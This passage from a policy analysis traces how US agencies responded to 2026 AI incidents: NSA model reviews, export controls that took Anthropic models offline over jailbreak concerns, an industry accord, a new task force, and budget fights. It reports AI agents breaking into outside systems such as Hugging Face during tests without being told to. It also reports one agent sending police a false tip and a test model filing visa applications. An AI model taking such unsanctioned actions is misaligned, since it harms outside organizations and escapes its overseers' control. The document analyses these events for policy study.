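| 2(f) | Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Federal personnel office | 1 August |
| 3(a) | Build a classified benchmark and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| 3(b) | Design a voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
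| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting hackers who use AI | Attorney General | No date |

Section 3 matters most to AI developers. Under 3(a), the three agencies must build a classified test of how well models can hack and decide the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Some commentators take this to mean that he sets the threshold, others that he rules on each model. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered, although CAISI tests for that danger as well.

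Under 3(b), developers may ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. They may also give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". This access comes before the first limited release, which may be long before the public one. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations and never released it generally. A company that followed the framework would give the government access to such a model before giving it to those organizations.

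Developers and the government would then choose the trusted partners together. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the administration could use such provisions against companies in conflict with it. Hickok objects to letting an intelligence agency help decide which organizations get the most powerful models first. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that foreign developers' own governments may not want them to hand a model to an American spy agency.

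Under Section 3(c), "this section" cannot be read as authority for a compulsory licence, but the government can still require one under another law. The Commerce Department did so ten days later.

### The memorandum and the halt to CAISI's reports

On 5 June Trump signed a second document, which was much more plainly aimed at speeding up military AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Within 120 days, they must update their buying rules to adopt new models quickly from several suppliers. They must also cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no supplier may have the ability to switch off or degrade a system the military depends on. A roadmap for secure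 computing centres and a test range for military and intelligence AI is due in 90 days.

The memorandum also gave the NSA new tasks. Its AI Security Center is to help willing companies protect their models, and this help may include joint exercises in attacking the models. The NSA's director and the Director of National Intelligence must write standard methods for testing AI used in national security. Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, and it does not mention CAISI.

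The memorandum is weak evidence that an AI shock accelerates military AI, because the Pentagon would probably have got most of what it contains without Mythos. Its rules on contracts were widely seen as a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also orders an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which officials already expected to make, as Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Mythos may have affected the timing and made access to the best models seem more urgent.

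The halt to CAISI's public reports is easier to connect to the shock. Cairncross, who was by then helping to run CAISI at Lutnick's invitation, was among the officials who imposed the halt while putting the June order into effect. The Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Bessent, who had wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence over the process.

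OpenAI objected to the weakening of CAISI. It published a policy plan calling for the office to have more resources and responsibilities, and its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the office's testing and its relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer CAISI, because the office could not block a model and security officials might want to delay one. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser, was also uneasy about the new process, but he was not defending CAISI. He warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

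Some of the discontinued reports had helped the United States compete with China. CAISI had published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that covered their security weaknesses. Republican senator Ted Budd made this point to Cairncross and Kratsios in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and asked them to let CAISI work alongside the agency and publish where possible. CAISI was still not publishing in November, according to the Associated Press.

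### Nineteen days offline

On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, called Bessent. Amazon believed users could jailbreak Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, bypassing their safeguards against misuse. The next day Lutnick, on Trump's instructions, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a letter imposing export controls was coming. After reading it, Amodei called back because he realized the company would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

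Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They also cover foreigners inside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that the letter barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

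Officials and Anthropic disagreed about who was to blame. Officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had known about the jailbreak risk and released the models anyway, and that it had failed to "honor" the order of 2 June. They had already threatened the company with export controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic said that the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable, and that the company had withdrawn the foreign organization's access without any threat.

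Cybersecurity experts later wrote in an open letter that other leading models had the weakness Amazon had found. If they were right, restricting one company's models did little for security. The complaint about the order is also odd, because the order asks for voluntary cooperation and so should be hard to disobey. Companies could reasonably conclude that they might lose a product if they refused to cooperate.

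CAISI had little say in the decision to impose the controls. Transformer reported that the office seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and mentioned reports that Fall had been briefed on the model's capabilities. But the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among people close to Trump, including Bessent, Wiles, Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls.

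CAISI had almost no part in deciding whether to stop the models, but it had some influence over when they could return. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic in Washington. Axios reported, citing a US official, that CAISI and the NSA both judged the company's first changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. The official had an interest in making the process sound rigorous, but the account is consistent with Transformer's.

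On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. In a post on X, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the export bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the models reaching the wrong people. The models became available again on 1 July. Meanwhile, according to DW, the government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI did so for about two weeks, though it had not received an export control letter.

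The controls also cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept older versions under earlier arrangements. For those weeks, Commerce's power over exports restrained the NSA's use of AI more than anything in the June order did.

Lutnick came out of the episode stronger. He had been out of favour in the White House, but by mid-June he was leading talks about access to advanced models at the G7 summit and standing beside Trump at a press conference, which Bessent also attended. The officials who had won in early June were arguing with each other two weeks later. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had been too slow. The Commerce Department gained influence, but its testing centre gained little.

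### What the NSA wants to do with the models

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete. It met its deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House did not publish the testing metrics either.

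That month the White House also told major developers that the framework would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. These models arguably have the greatest need for review before release, because their developers cannot withdraw them afterwards. Anthropic could switch off Fable in an evening only because it ran on computers the company controlled.

On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, made the remark quoted earlier about wanting access to all the models, meaning those across the commercial market. He described an increasingly aggressive effort to obtain and deploy them. Defense One reported that he did not name the companies involved or disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy on government computers, or testing how well it breaks into classified networks.

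According to Defense One, the New York Times had reported that month that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The June order allows the framework to limit how the government uses the models it receives. A developer might insist that the NSA only test a model and not use it in operations, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it lets developers do this.

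### A displaced tester or a new kind of review

The evidence is strong that security agencies displaced a civilian tester as the decision-maker. In May, a civilian office called itself the industry's main contact in the government. By mid-June, the director of an intelligence agency had made the central ruling, and the civilian office could not publish. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the Biden administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the June memorandum moves testing inside the security agencies.

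But CAISI had little authority to lose, and it kept testing. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the memorandum and the Biden directive it replaced, at least in policy for the security agencies. Some of CAISI's trouble also came from the White House's quarrel with Anthropic, which might have led the office to lose its director even without Mythos.

The opposing argument is that the shock pushed a government hostile to regulation into reviewing models before release. Ropes & Gray calls the June order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluation before deployment. It was the first presidential order on the subject, but CAISI was already evaluating unreleased models. The order added a presidential mandate, a threshold and a time limit, and it brought in several agencies with larger budgets and more influence. Ropes & Gray also expects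 that companies may come to feel obliged to follow a voluntary process, as the treatment of Anthropic suggested within two weeks.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She judges the process by whether officials follow published thresholds and deadlines or use their discretion, which rests on relationships and often on politics. Officials can publish thresholds without revealing their tests. For decades, export rules have published the strength, in bits, at which encryption needs review, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could publish a similar threshold for AI models, based on computing power or broad abilities, and keep the hacking tests secret. They have not done so, which makes the new process look more discretionary.

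Mythos did lead to real restraint. The government forced two models offline for nineteen days and delayed the wide release of a third. But it did this through export law and informal pressure, before the June order's review process existed. There is no public evidence that the process had changed or delayed any model by the end of August, when it was only a month old. CAISI's displacement is therefore better documented than the benefits of the new review.

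It is still unclear why the White House chose the NSA for the benchmark when CAISI tested for the same abilities. Secrecy cannot be the whole reason, because CAISI's agreements already allowed classified testing. The NSA knows far more about real attacks than CAISI does, which probably mattered a lot. But CAISI also had few allies when officials were writing the order. It had just lost a director over his ties to Anthropic, and Lutnick, the cabinet member responsible for it, was out of favour. Bessent and Cairncross had the influence then, and Trump had already signed the order by the time Lutnick regained his.

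## July to December 2026: AI agents that broke into outside systems

The spring alarm over Claude Mythos Preview was about what hackers might do with a model, but by summer the concern was what AI agents had done without being told to. In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores and distributes AI models and data for developers. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests going back to April, and it disclosed a fourth case in September. That month, OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites, and it paused training of its latest models.

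Judging by earlier disasters, these incidents should have favoured regulators. The best-known victim was an American company, and nobody could blame a foreign state because OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their own models were responsible. The government already had a consumer regulator and a testing office. *AISN #79*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported in August that members of Congress were demanding urgent action. Even the industry was divided. Some of its leaders had asked Washington for federal regulation in the weeks before October, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, and Trump had ruled it out.

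No injuries have been reported from the incidents, but the accident at Three Mile Island injured nobody either. The condition that clearly wasn't met was having no foreign rival, because Trump's officials still believed that China would gain if American companies slowed down.

### An inquiry that may have come first

The FTC could investigate the companies without a new law. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks and began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If Axios is right, the break-ins did not cause the inquiry, though they may have widened it or made a lawsuit more likely.

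The FTC's law is also hard to apply to the break-ins. To prove that a practice is unfair, the commission must show substantial injury to consumers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, not working for customers. A deception case would be easier if a company had overstated its safeguards to customers. Either case could end in a binding settlement, which none of the other federal responses that autumn could produce.

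### The Accord of 29 September

Trump's main answer to the companies was a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's testing centre examine its models, did not sign.

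The Accord is one page long, and the law firm Crowell & Moring summarizes it in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies promise to monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor reviews them, and a committee of the company's board oversees compliance. The clause on unintended access directly addresses the summer's incidents. In June the president had asked the government to examine powerful models before release, but now he was asking the companies to examine themselves, which the law firm describes as a move in the opposite direction.

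In early November the administration still had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. It set some dates on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the six companies. According to the White House's account in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by the same day. The first agreed standards will therefore come six months after the attack on Hugging Face, and each company will apply them to itself.

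Self-policing has some value, but the nuclear industry's own inspectors needed a regulator behind them after Three Mile Island, and the Accord has no regulator with the power to shut anything down. Its auditors will also work for the companies they audit, as financial auditors do. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect financial auditors under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Accord's published terms don't create a similar body.

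Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and helps lead Trump's task force, told CNBC in October that officials would not just "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. He pointed to existing rules on product liability and corporate responsibility but did not explain which law would let officials enforce a voluntary pledge.

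### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. He had floated the idea in September, but the announcement surprised Congress and much of the industry, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian report based on a copy of the charter that Politico obtained. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The vice chairs are Kupor, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and officials from the NSA and the health department. Two outsiders advise the task force. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, advises on national security, and the investor David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, advises on technology.

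The White House had not published the charter when newspapers described it in October. It covers threats to banks, energy, transport, farming and emergency services, with particular attention to biosecurity and the water supply. The Force must report to Trump within 120 days on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and possible harm from overregulation. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times.

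Such a duty would go further than anything in the June order or the Accord, since both depend on companies' consent. It would also solve a problem from the summer, when officials and the public learned how Anthropic's models had behaved in tests going back to April only because the company chose to disclose it at the end of July.

But the Force's leaders put American leadership in AI first. In his announcement, Trump gave it the task of keeping the country ahead. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", as Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reported. He argued that falling behind would increase the risks, especially from adversaries, and that leading would help the country deal with those risks. Kupor argued against slowing down because there is "no magical kill switch" that would stop other countries too.

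Clayton's argument is reasonable if the danger is a Chinese model that breaks into American networks. It does much less to address the events that prompted the Accord a few days earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the world's leading AI developers when their agents broke into outside systems, so being ahead had not prevented the failures. A lead might give a company time to fix its test systems, but only if someone made it use the time that way.

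### The first meeting and what came after

The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force would commission a study from the president's council of science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The third subject is the closest to what went wrong in the summer. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited.

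That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Stan adds that Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a group on the Accord, while Michael is to build the system companies will use to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

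So the task that most resembles regulation went to a Pentagon official. Michael's system may send its reports to a civilian agency, since accounts of the meeting do not name the recipient. The choice matters because companies report more candidly to a body that cannot punish them. Since 1976, American pilots have sent confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which runs the scheme for the aviation regulator because NASA cannot take away their licences. The Pentagon is a major customer of AI companies, and it had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year. A company with a defence contract to lose might delay reporting an embarrassing failure, or describe it as narrowly as the rules allowed.

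The 120 days run until about 12 February 2027. The charter lets the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles as of October, extend the Force or move its functions to another agency. The summer's incidents would have given a lasting source of information about every major developer to a capability agency if the reporting system ended up in the NSA, or to a restraint agency if it went to the FTC or CISA.

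Few other results had appeared by early December. The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that it is led by Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, two senior officials under Attorney General Todd Blanche. According to a law firm's summary, Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force is to coordinate civil and criminal cases involving AI, recommend priorities and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". At the task force's request, prosecutors are to notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle.

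The memorandum targets misuse by foreign states, criminal organizations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. It does not list agents that break into companies on their own. Prosecutors might treat the developer of such an agent as the wrongdoer, but they would then have to show what its staff intended or knew. Clayton's counterpart in the Justice Department would therefore be better prepared for what people feared in the spring, a hacker with a powerful model, than for the summer's events.

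The Force has critics on both sides. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who later introduced the bill on mandatory NSA reviews, asked whether the Force would produce real protections or only publicity. Frances Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser, argued in December that it should pursue American advantage, in RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026).

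### What the membership suggests

The choice of Clayton looks like strong evidence that a security agency had won again. He heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA, and his new role put him in charge of what *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) called "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions". No earlier shock covered here, not even the attacks of 11 September, gave an intelligence chief that responsibility.

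But Trump may have chosen Clayton more as a lawyer whom companies would trust than as Director of National Intelligence, a post he had held only since 3 August. Clayton chaired the SEC, which regulates financial markets, during Trump's first term. He told the Wall Street Journal that the SEC and the Federal Reserve had worked out models of risk with the financial industry, and he expects AI rules to develop through similar dialogue.

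Michael's appointment is harder to explain that way. His Pentagon duties are research and engineering, and he was given the incident-reporting work. The NSA's place on the Force also gives the intelligence agencies a say regardless of Clayton's background.

Ferguson is the main evidence on the other side, since he is the only one of the four leaders who runs a restraint agency. The FTC is investigating companies whose lead the Force is supposed to protect, and the Supreme Court's June ruling lets the president dismiss him at will. Membership could give the FTC information from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but it could also make it harder for Ferguson to bring a case that the White House thought would hurt an American company in the race with China. A lawsuit against one of the six signatories would be good evidence that the FTC had kept its independence.

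Kupor spent years as a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and now runs a personnel office, so he represents neither the safety institutions nor the military. He has described a Force that relies on law enforcement and will focus less on assessing what models can do than on setting standards from existing criminal and civil law, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. That approach could give work to the FTC and the Justice Department, but it leaves little for a centre whose expertise is in assessing models. Lawyers quoted in the same report doubt that product-liability and anti-hacking laws will work well, because legislators did not write them with AI in mind.

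### The testing centre without a head

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, should have been useful after the summer, because it could have tried to reproduce the agents' behaviour and told other companies what to look for. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, says there is still no standard process for testing the safety of agents that act in the real world, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of Associated Press reporting. In one recent case, an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

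The centre got weaker instead. Chris Fall, who had replaced Collin Burns as director in the spring, resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute, NIST, has also been acting director since then. Other staff left too. The centre receives $10 million a year. In November it was still not publishing its assessments, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Such an informal arrangement has no published terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the White House only reads the centre's findings or can change them. Critics fear that it will change them to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues more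 broadly that letting AI companies police their own models weakens independent checks.

Others expect the tie to the president's staff to bring CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The president's backing helped NASA against the Pentagon in 1958, but NASA also had a statute behind it. CAISSI has none, and there is no public evidence that Trump wants it to be larger. The privacy board that Congress created in 2004 is a less encouraging precedent, because its place in the president's office exposed its first report to White House editing.

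A centre that reports privately to the White House might receive more money because its findings embarrass nobody. Its budget alone would therefore be weak evidence of whether the summer's events had strengthened safety testing. Better evidence would be whether it publishes an assessment of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Two different events, similar answers

The spring and summer shocks differed in who was to blame, yet the federal response changed less than the events did.

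| | Spring shock | Summer shock |
|---|---|---|
| What alarmed officials | Hackers might use a powerful model | Companies' own agents broke into outside systems |
| Main response | Voluntary review before release | Voluntary self-policing, then a task force |
| Official with the leading role | Director of the NSA | Director of National Intelligence |
| Government compulsion | Export controls that took two models offline | None by early December; the FTC's inquiry continued |
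| Commerce's testing centre | Told to stop publishing | No permanent head, still not publishing |

Intelligence and defence officials kept the leading roles after the second shock. If the account of an event decided which agency led, the lead should have moved towards the FTC or the testing centre. The outcome fits the view that agencies' existing strength and standing with the president matter more than the facts of the event. The event did change what officials discussed. Monitoring models in training, reporting incidents and controlling agents had little place in the June order, but all were on the agenda by October. The FTC also gained a seat that it had not had in the spring.

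The two cases are not independent tests, however, because the same president, with mostly the same advisers, responded to both, and the second response built on arrangements from the first. Cairncross had been involved with the testing centre since spring and now helped run the group on the Accord. A president who disliked regulation less might have responded differently to the summer's events. Under this administration, a change in the kind of event was not enough to change which agency led, but the comparison is weak evidence about other administrations.

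The government also used less force in the summer than it had in June, even though the companies were more clearly at fault. In June the Commerce Department could act under export law because foreigners could reach Anthropic's models. Officials had no comparable tool when an American company's agents attacked another American company. Kupor's plan to rely on existing law will run into this gap. The reporting duty in the charter would fill only part of it, since reporting an incident does not require stopping the system that caused it. OpenAI's own pauses, the most visible restraint after the break-ins, may have reduced the pressure to find a tool, but the company could end them when it chose.

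The summer shock also does not clearly support the claim that a crisis speeds up military AI. It did not directly produce a new weapons programme or a larger defence budget. Capability agencies gained the chair of the Force, responsibility for designing the reporting system and a position close to the companies' secrets. Those gains cost almost nothing and could disappear when the charter expires. They could also become permanent if the chief of staff moved the Force's functions to an intelligence agency before Congress passed its own law.

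## How Congress divides money and legal powers

After the summer's break-ins, capability agencies gained seats and assignments that the president could grant without Congress. Money and lasting legal authority have to come from Congress, which spent the autumn of 2026 on a late budget and rival AI bills that would put different officials in charge.

### Last year's budget, and the occasional jump

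Most budgets stay close to the previous year's. In *The Politics of the Budgetary Process* (1964), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky explained that members of Congress cannot reconsider every programme each year, so they argue mainly about the change from last year. He called the part of a budget that everyone expects to continue the "base". An agency's "fair share" is the portion it expects of any general increase or decrease in spending.

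In 1966 Wildavsky, Otto Davis and Michael Dempster tested this idea on 56 civilian agencies over the years 1947 to 1963. In their simplest model, an agency asks for a fixed multiple of last year's budget, and Congress grants a fixed fraction of the request, with some random variation. If an agency asks for 8 per cent more each year and Congress grants 97 per cent of the request, the budget grows by about 4.8 per cent a year (1.08 × 0.97 ≈ 1.048). These rules fitted most agencies well, though the multiples sometimes shifted after a political change. At 4.8 per cent a year, an agency starting with CAISI's $10 million would take about fifty years to reach $100 million.

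*The Politics of Attention* (2005), by Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, examines yearly percentage changes in dozens of categories of federal spending since the Second World War. If many small, independent pressures decided budgets, these changes would form a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner instead found far more tiny changes, fewer moderate ones, and more very large increases and cuts than a bell curve would have. They attribute this pattern to limited attention. Officials neglect a problem while they are busy with others, then make up for the delay all at once when something forces them to look at it. Rules that make action difficult, such as the need for votes in two chambers, lengthen the delay and make the eventual change larger.

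NIH funding for biodefence research grew more than thirtyfold in the three years after 2001, which is a jump of this kind. But the pattern describes how often budgets jump and is little help in predicting which agency will benefit. Doubling CAISI's budget would also count as a huge jump, though it would cost about as much as five minutes of spending from a trillion-dollar annual defence budget.

### Why a large agency can spend faster

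An appropriation lets an agency commit money up to a limit, often within a fixed period. The Pentagon usually gets one year for running costs, two for research and three for most weapons purchases. Appropriators tend to treat leftover money as a sign that an agency asked for too much, so an agency that can spend quickly has an advantage.

DARPA spends most of its money on research contracts with companies and universities. Its fiscal 2026 budget is $4.322 billion, nearly $4 million for each of its roughly 1,100 employees. A programme manager with extra funds can often extend work already under way with contractors who have cleared staff and secure rooms. CAISI's own testers do its main work. An extra $50 million would equal about four days of DARPA's budget and five years of CAISI's. If CAISI spent $30 million of it on testers who cost $300,000 a year each, it would have to recruit 100 people,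 many of them from the companies whose models they would be testing.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar point to a House committee in July, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He thought the office needed more resources partly because the experts it wants can easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested recruiting them for limited "tours of duty" in government.

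The annual defence authorization act also helps the Pentagon. The armed services committees review the Pentagon's programmes every year, so an official who wants a new AI project knows when and whom to ask. CAISI's supporters have had to seek House floor time for a separate bill.

Despite these limits, a small office can grow. After 11 September the Transportation Security Administration hired more than 50,000 screeners in about a year, because Congress had assigned it the task by law and wanted it done quickly. CAISI could also spend new money on computing time or pay the Energy Department's laboratories, which already employ cleared scientists, to run some of its tests. But testers with rare skills are harder to find than airport screeners, and only Congress can change pay scales.

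### The budgets in early December 2026

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026 without new annual appropriations. A stopgap law kept agencies funded at fiscal 2026 levels until midnight on 11 December, as FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reported. The amounts in the last column are proposals.

| Agency or programme | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
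|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million | Up to $20 million, if a House bill passes and appropriators agree |
| CISA | about $2.60 billion | $2.68 billion in the Senate committee's draft |
| DARPA | $4.322 billion | No final figure |
| Pentagon drones and autonomous systems | $13.4 billion requested | $53.6 billion requested for drone production; $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them in the Senate committee's draft |
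| Government-owned AI infrastructure for the Pentagon | not given | $46 billion requested |

FedScoop reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to 2026, so the stopgap began a fourth year at that level. Stopgap laws usually bar agencies from starting new programmes. The White House can ask for exceptions, and in late November it sought them for munitions and Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, according to headlines in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A stopgap does more harm to an office that cannot hire without a larger budget than to a department whose priorities get exceptions.

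The yearly bill that funds CAISI also funds the FBI, NASA and the weather service. A House committee approved its version in May by 32 votes to 28. That version would cut science agencies, including CAISI's parent institute, by 31 per cent, according to Mondaq's *A Bipartisan Bright Spot* (2026). The Senate committee's version totals $81.1 billion, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at the institute. All these agencies share one total, so a larger CAISI would compete for money with the FBI and NASA, not with DARPA. But $100 million for CAISI would be only about an eighth of one per cent of the Senate bill.

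The Senate draft gives CISA the kind of increase Wildavsky would have expected, $77 million or about 3 per cent. MeriTalk reported that more than $60 million is meant to fill critical positions. At least $5 million would go to AI tools for testing civilian agencies' defences. Banks had been one of the main worries in the spring, and the senators responded by asking the Treasury, in its draft bill, for a briefing on AI risks within 180 days. They left the Treasury's cybersecurity account at $59 million, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*.

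The Pentagon's request is the only large increase. The administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for defence, including $350 billion through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority. The money for drones and AI infrastructure was in the reconciliation part, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. House appropriators called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", and Senate Republicans moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their regular bill, which has far less for drones than the administration wanted.

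Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations panel, argued in late November that Congress was out of time for reconciliation. He expected a final defence total closer to $1 trillion. Republicans lose control of both chambers in January, after which the $46 billion would need Democratic votes. The defence request was already public by May, before the summer's break-ins. The request shows what the administration wanted for military AI, but it is poor evidence that an AI shock made Congress pay for it.

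The president does not always get money for AI, even when he treats it as a national priority. Both chambers rejected his $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senators proposed about $468 million across three of the department's offices for the Genesis Mission, its programme to speed up science with AI.

### Dividing an invented $10 billion

Suppose an AI incident frightens Congress into voting $10 billion in emergency money, and lawmakers divide it between CAISI and DARPA in proportion to their fiscal 2026 budgets. CAISI's share is its own budget divided by the two budgets together:

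10 ÷ (10 + 4,322) = 0.0023, or 0.23 per cent

CAISI therefore gets about $23 million and DARPA about $9.98 billion. If Congress had already raised CAISI's budget tenfold, to $100 million, CAISI's share would be 100 ÷ 4,422, or about 2.3 per cent, and it would get $226 million.

Most of DARPA's budget pays for work other than AI, such as biology, materials and new microchips, though many of those projects use AI in some way. Counting only a tenth of that budget as AI work would change the split between CAISI and DARPA by the same amount as raising CAISI's budget tenfold. The Pentagon's budget lines for AI and drones are a more direct comparison, and CAISI gets a smaller share in that comparison.

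| The other budget | CAISI's part of $10 billion, starting from $10 million | Starting from $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, $4.322 billion | $23 million | $226 million |
| Drones and drone defence in the Senate draft, $6.2 billion | $16 million | $159 million |
| Requested AI infrastructure, $46 billion | $2.2 million | $22 million |
| Requested AI infrastructure and drones, $99.6 billion | $1.0 million | $10 million |

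These lines are also an imprecise measure of military AI. Much of the drone money would buy aircraft and their parts, and the $46 billion was a single investment that Congress had not approved. The figure for AI alone probably falls within the range of these rows, and it depends on whether a drone that steers itself counts as AI.

Even the smallest useful share, an extra $23 million, would raise CAISI's budget to $33 million, more than three times its present level and well above the $20 million that the House bill authorizes. The rule would also more than triple DARPA's budget, which would remain 432 times the size of CAISI's.

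Congress does not divide emergency money by formula. After the anthrax letters, it gave most of the increase in biodefence funding to health agencies that had started with far less than the Pentagon. The proportional split is still a useful baseline for judging a real emergency bill. If a bill divided money between CAISI and DARPA and gave CAISI 1 per cent, Congress would have favoured testing, because CAISI would receive about four times its proportional share, even though DARPA would receive the other 99 per cent.

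### The missing $80 million

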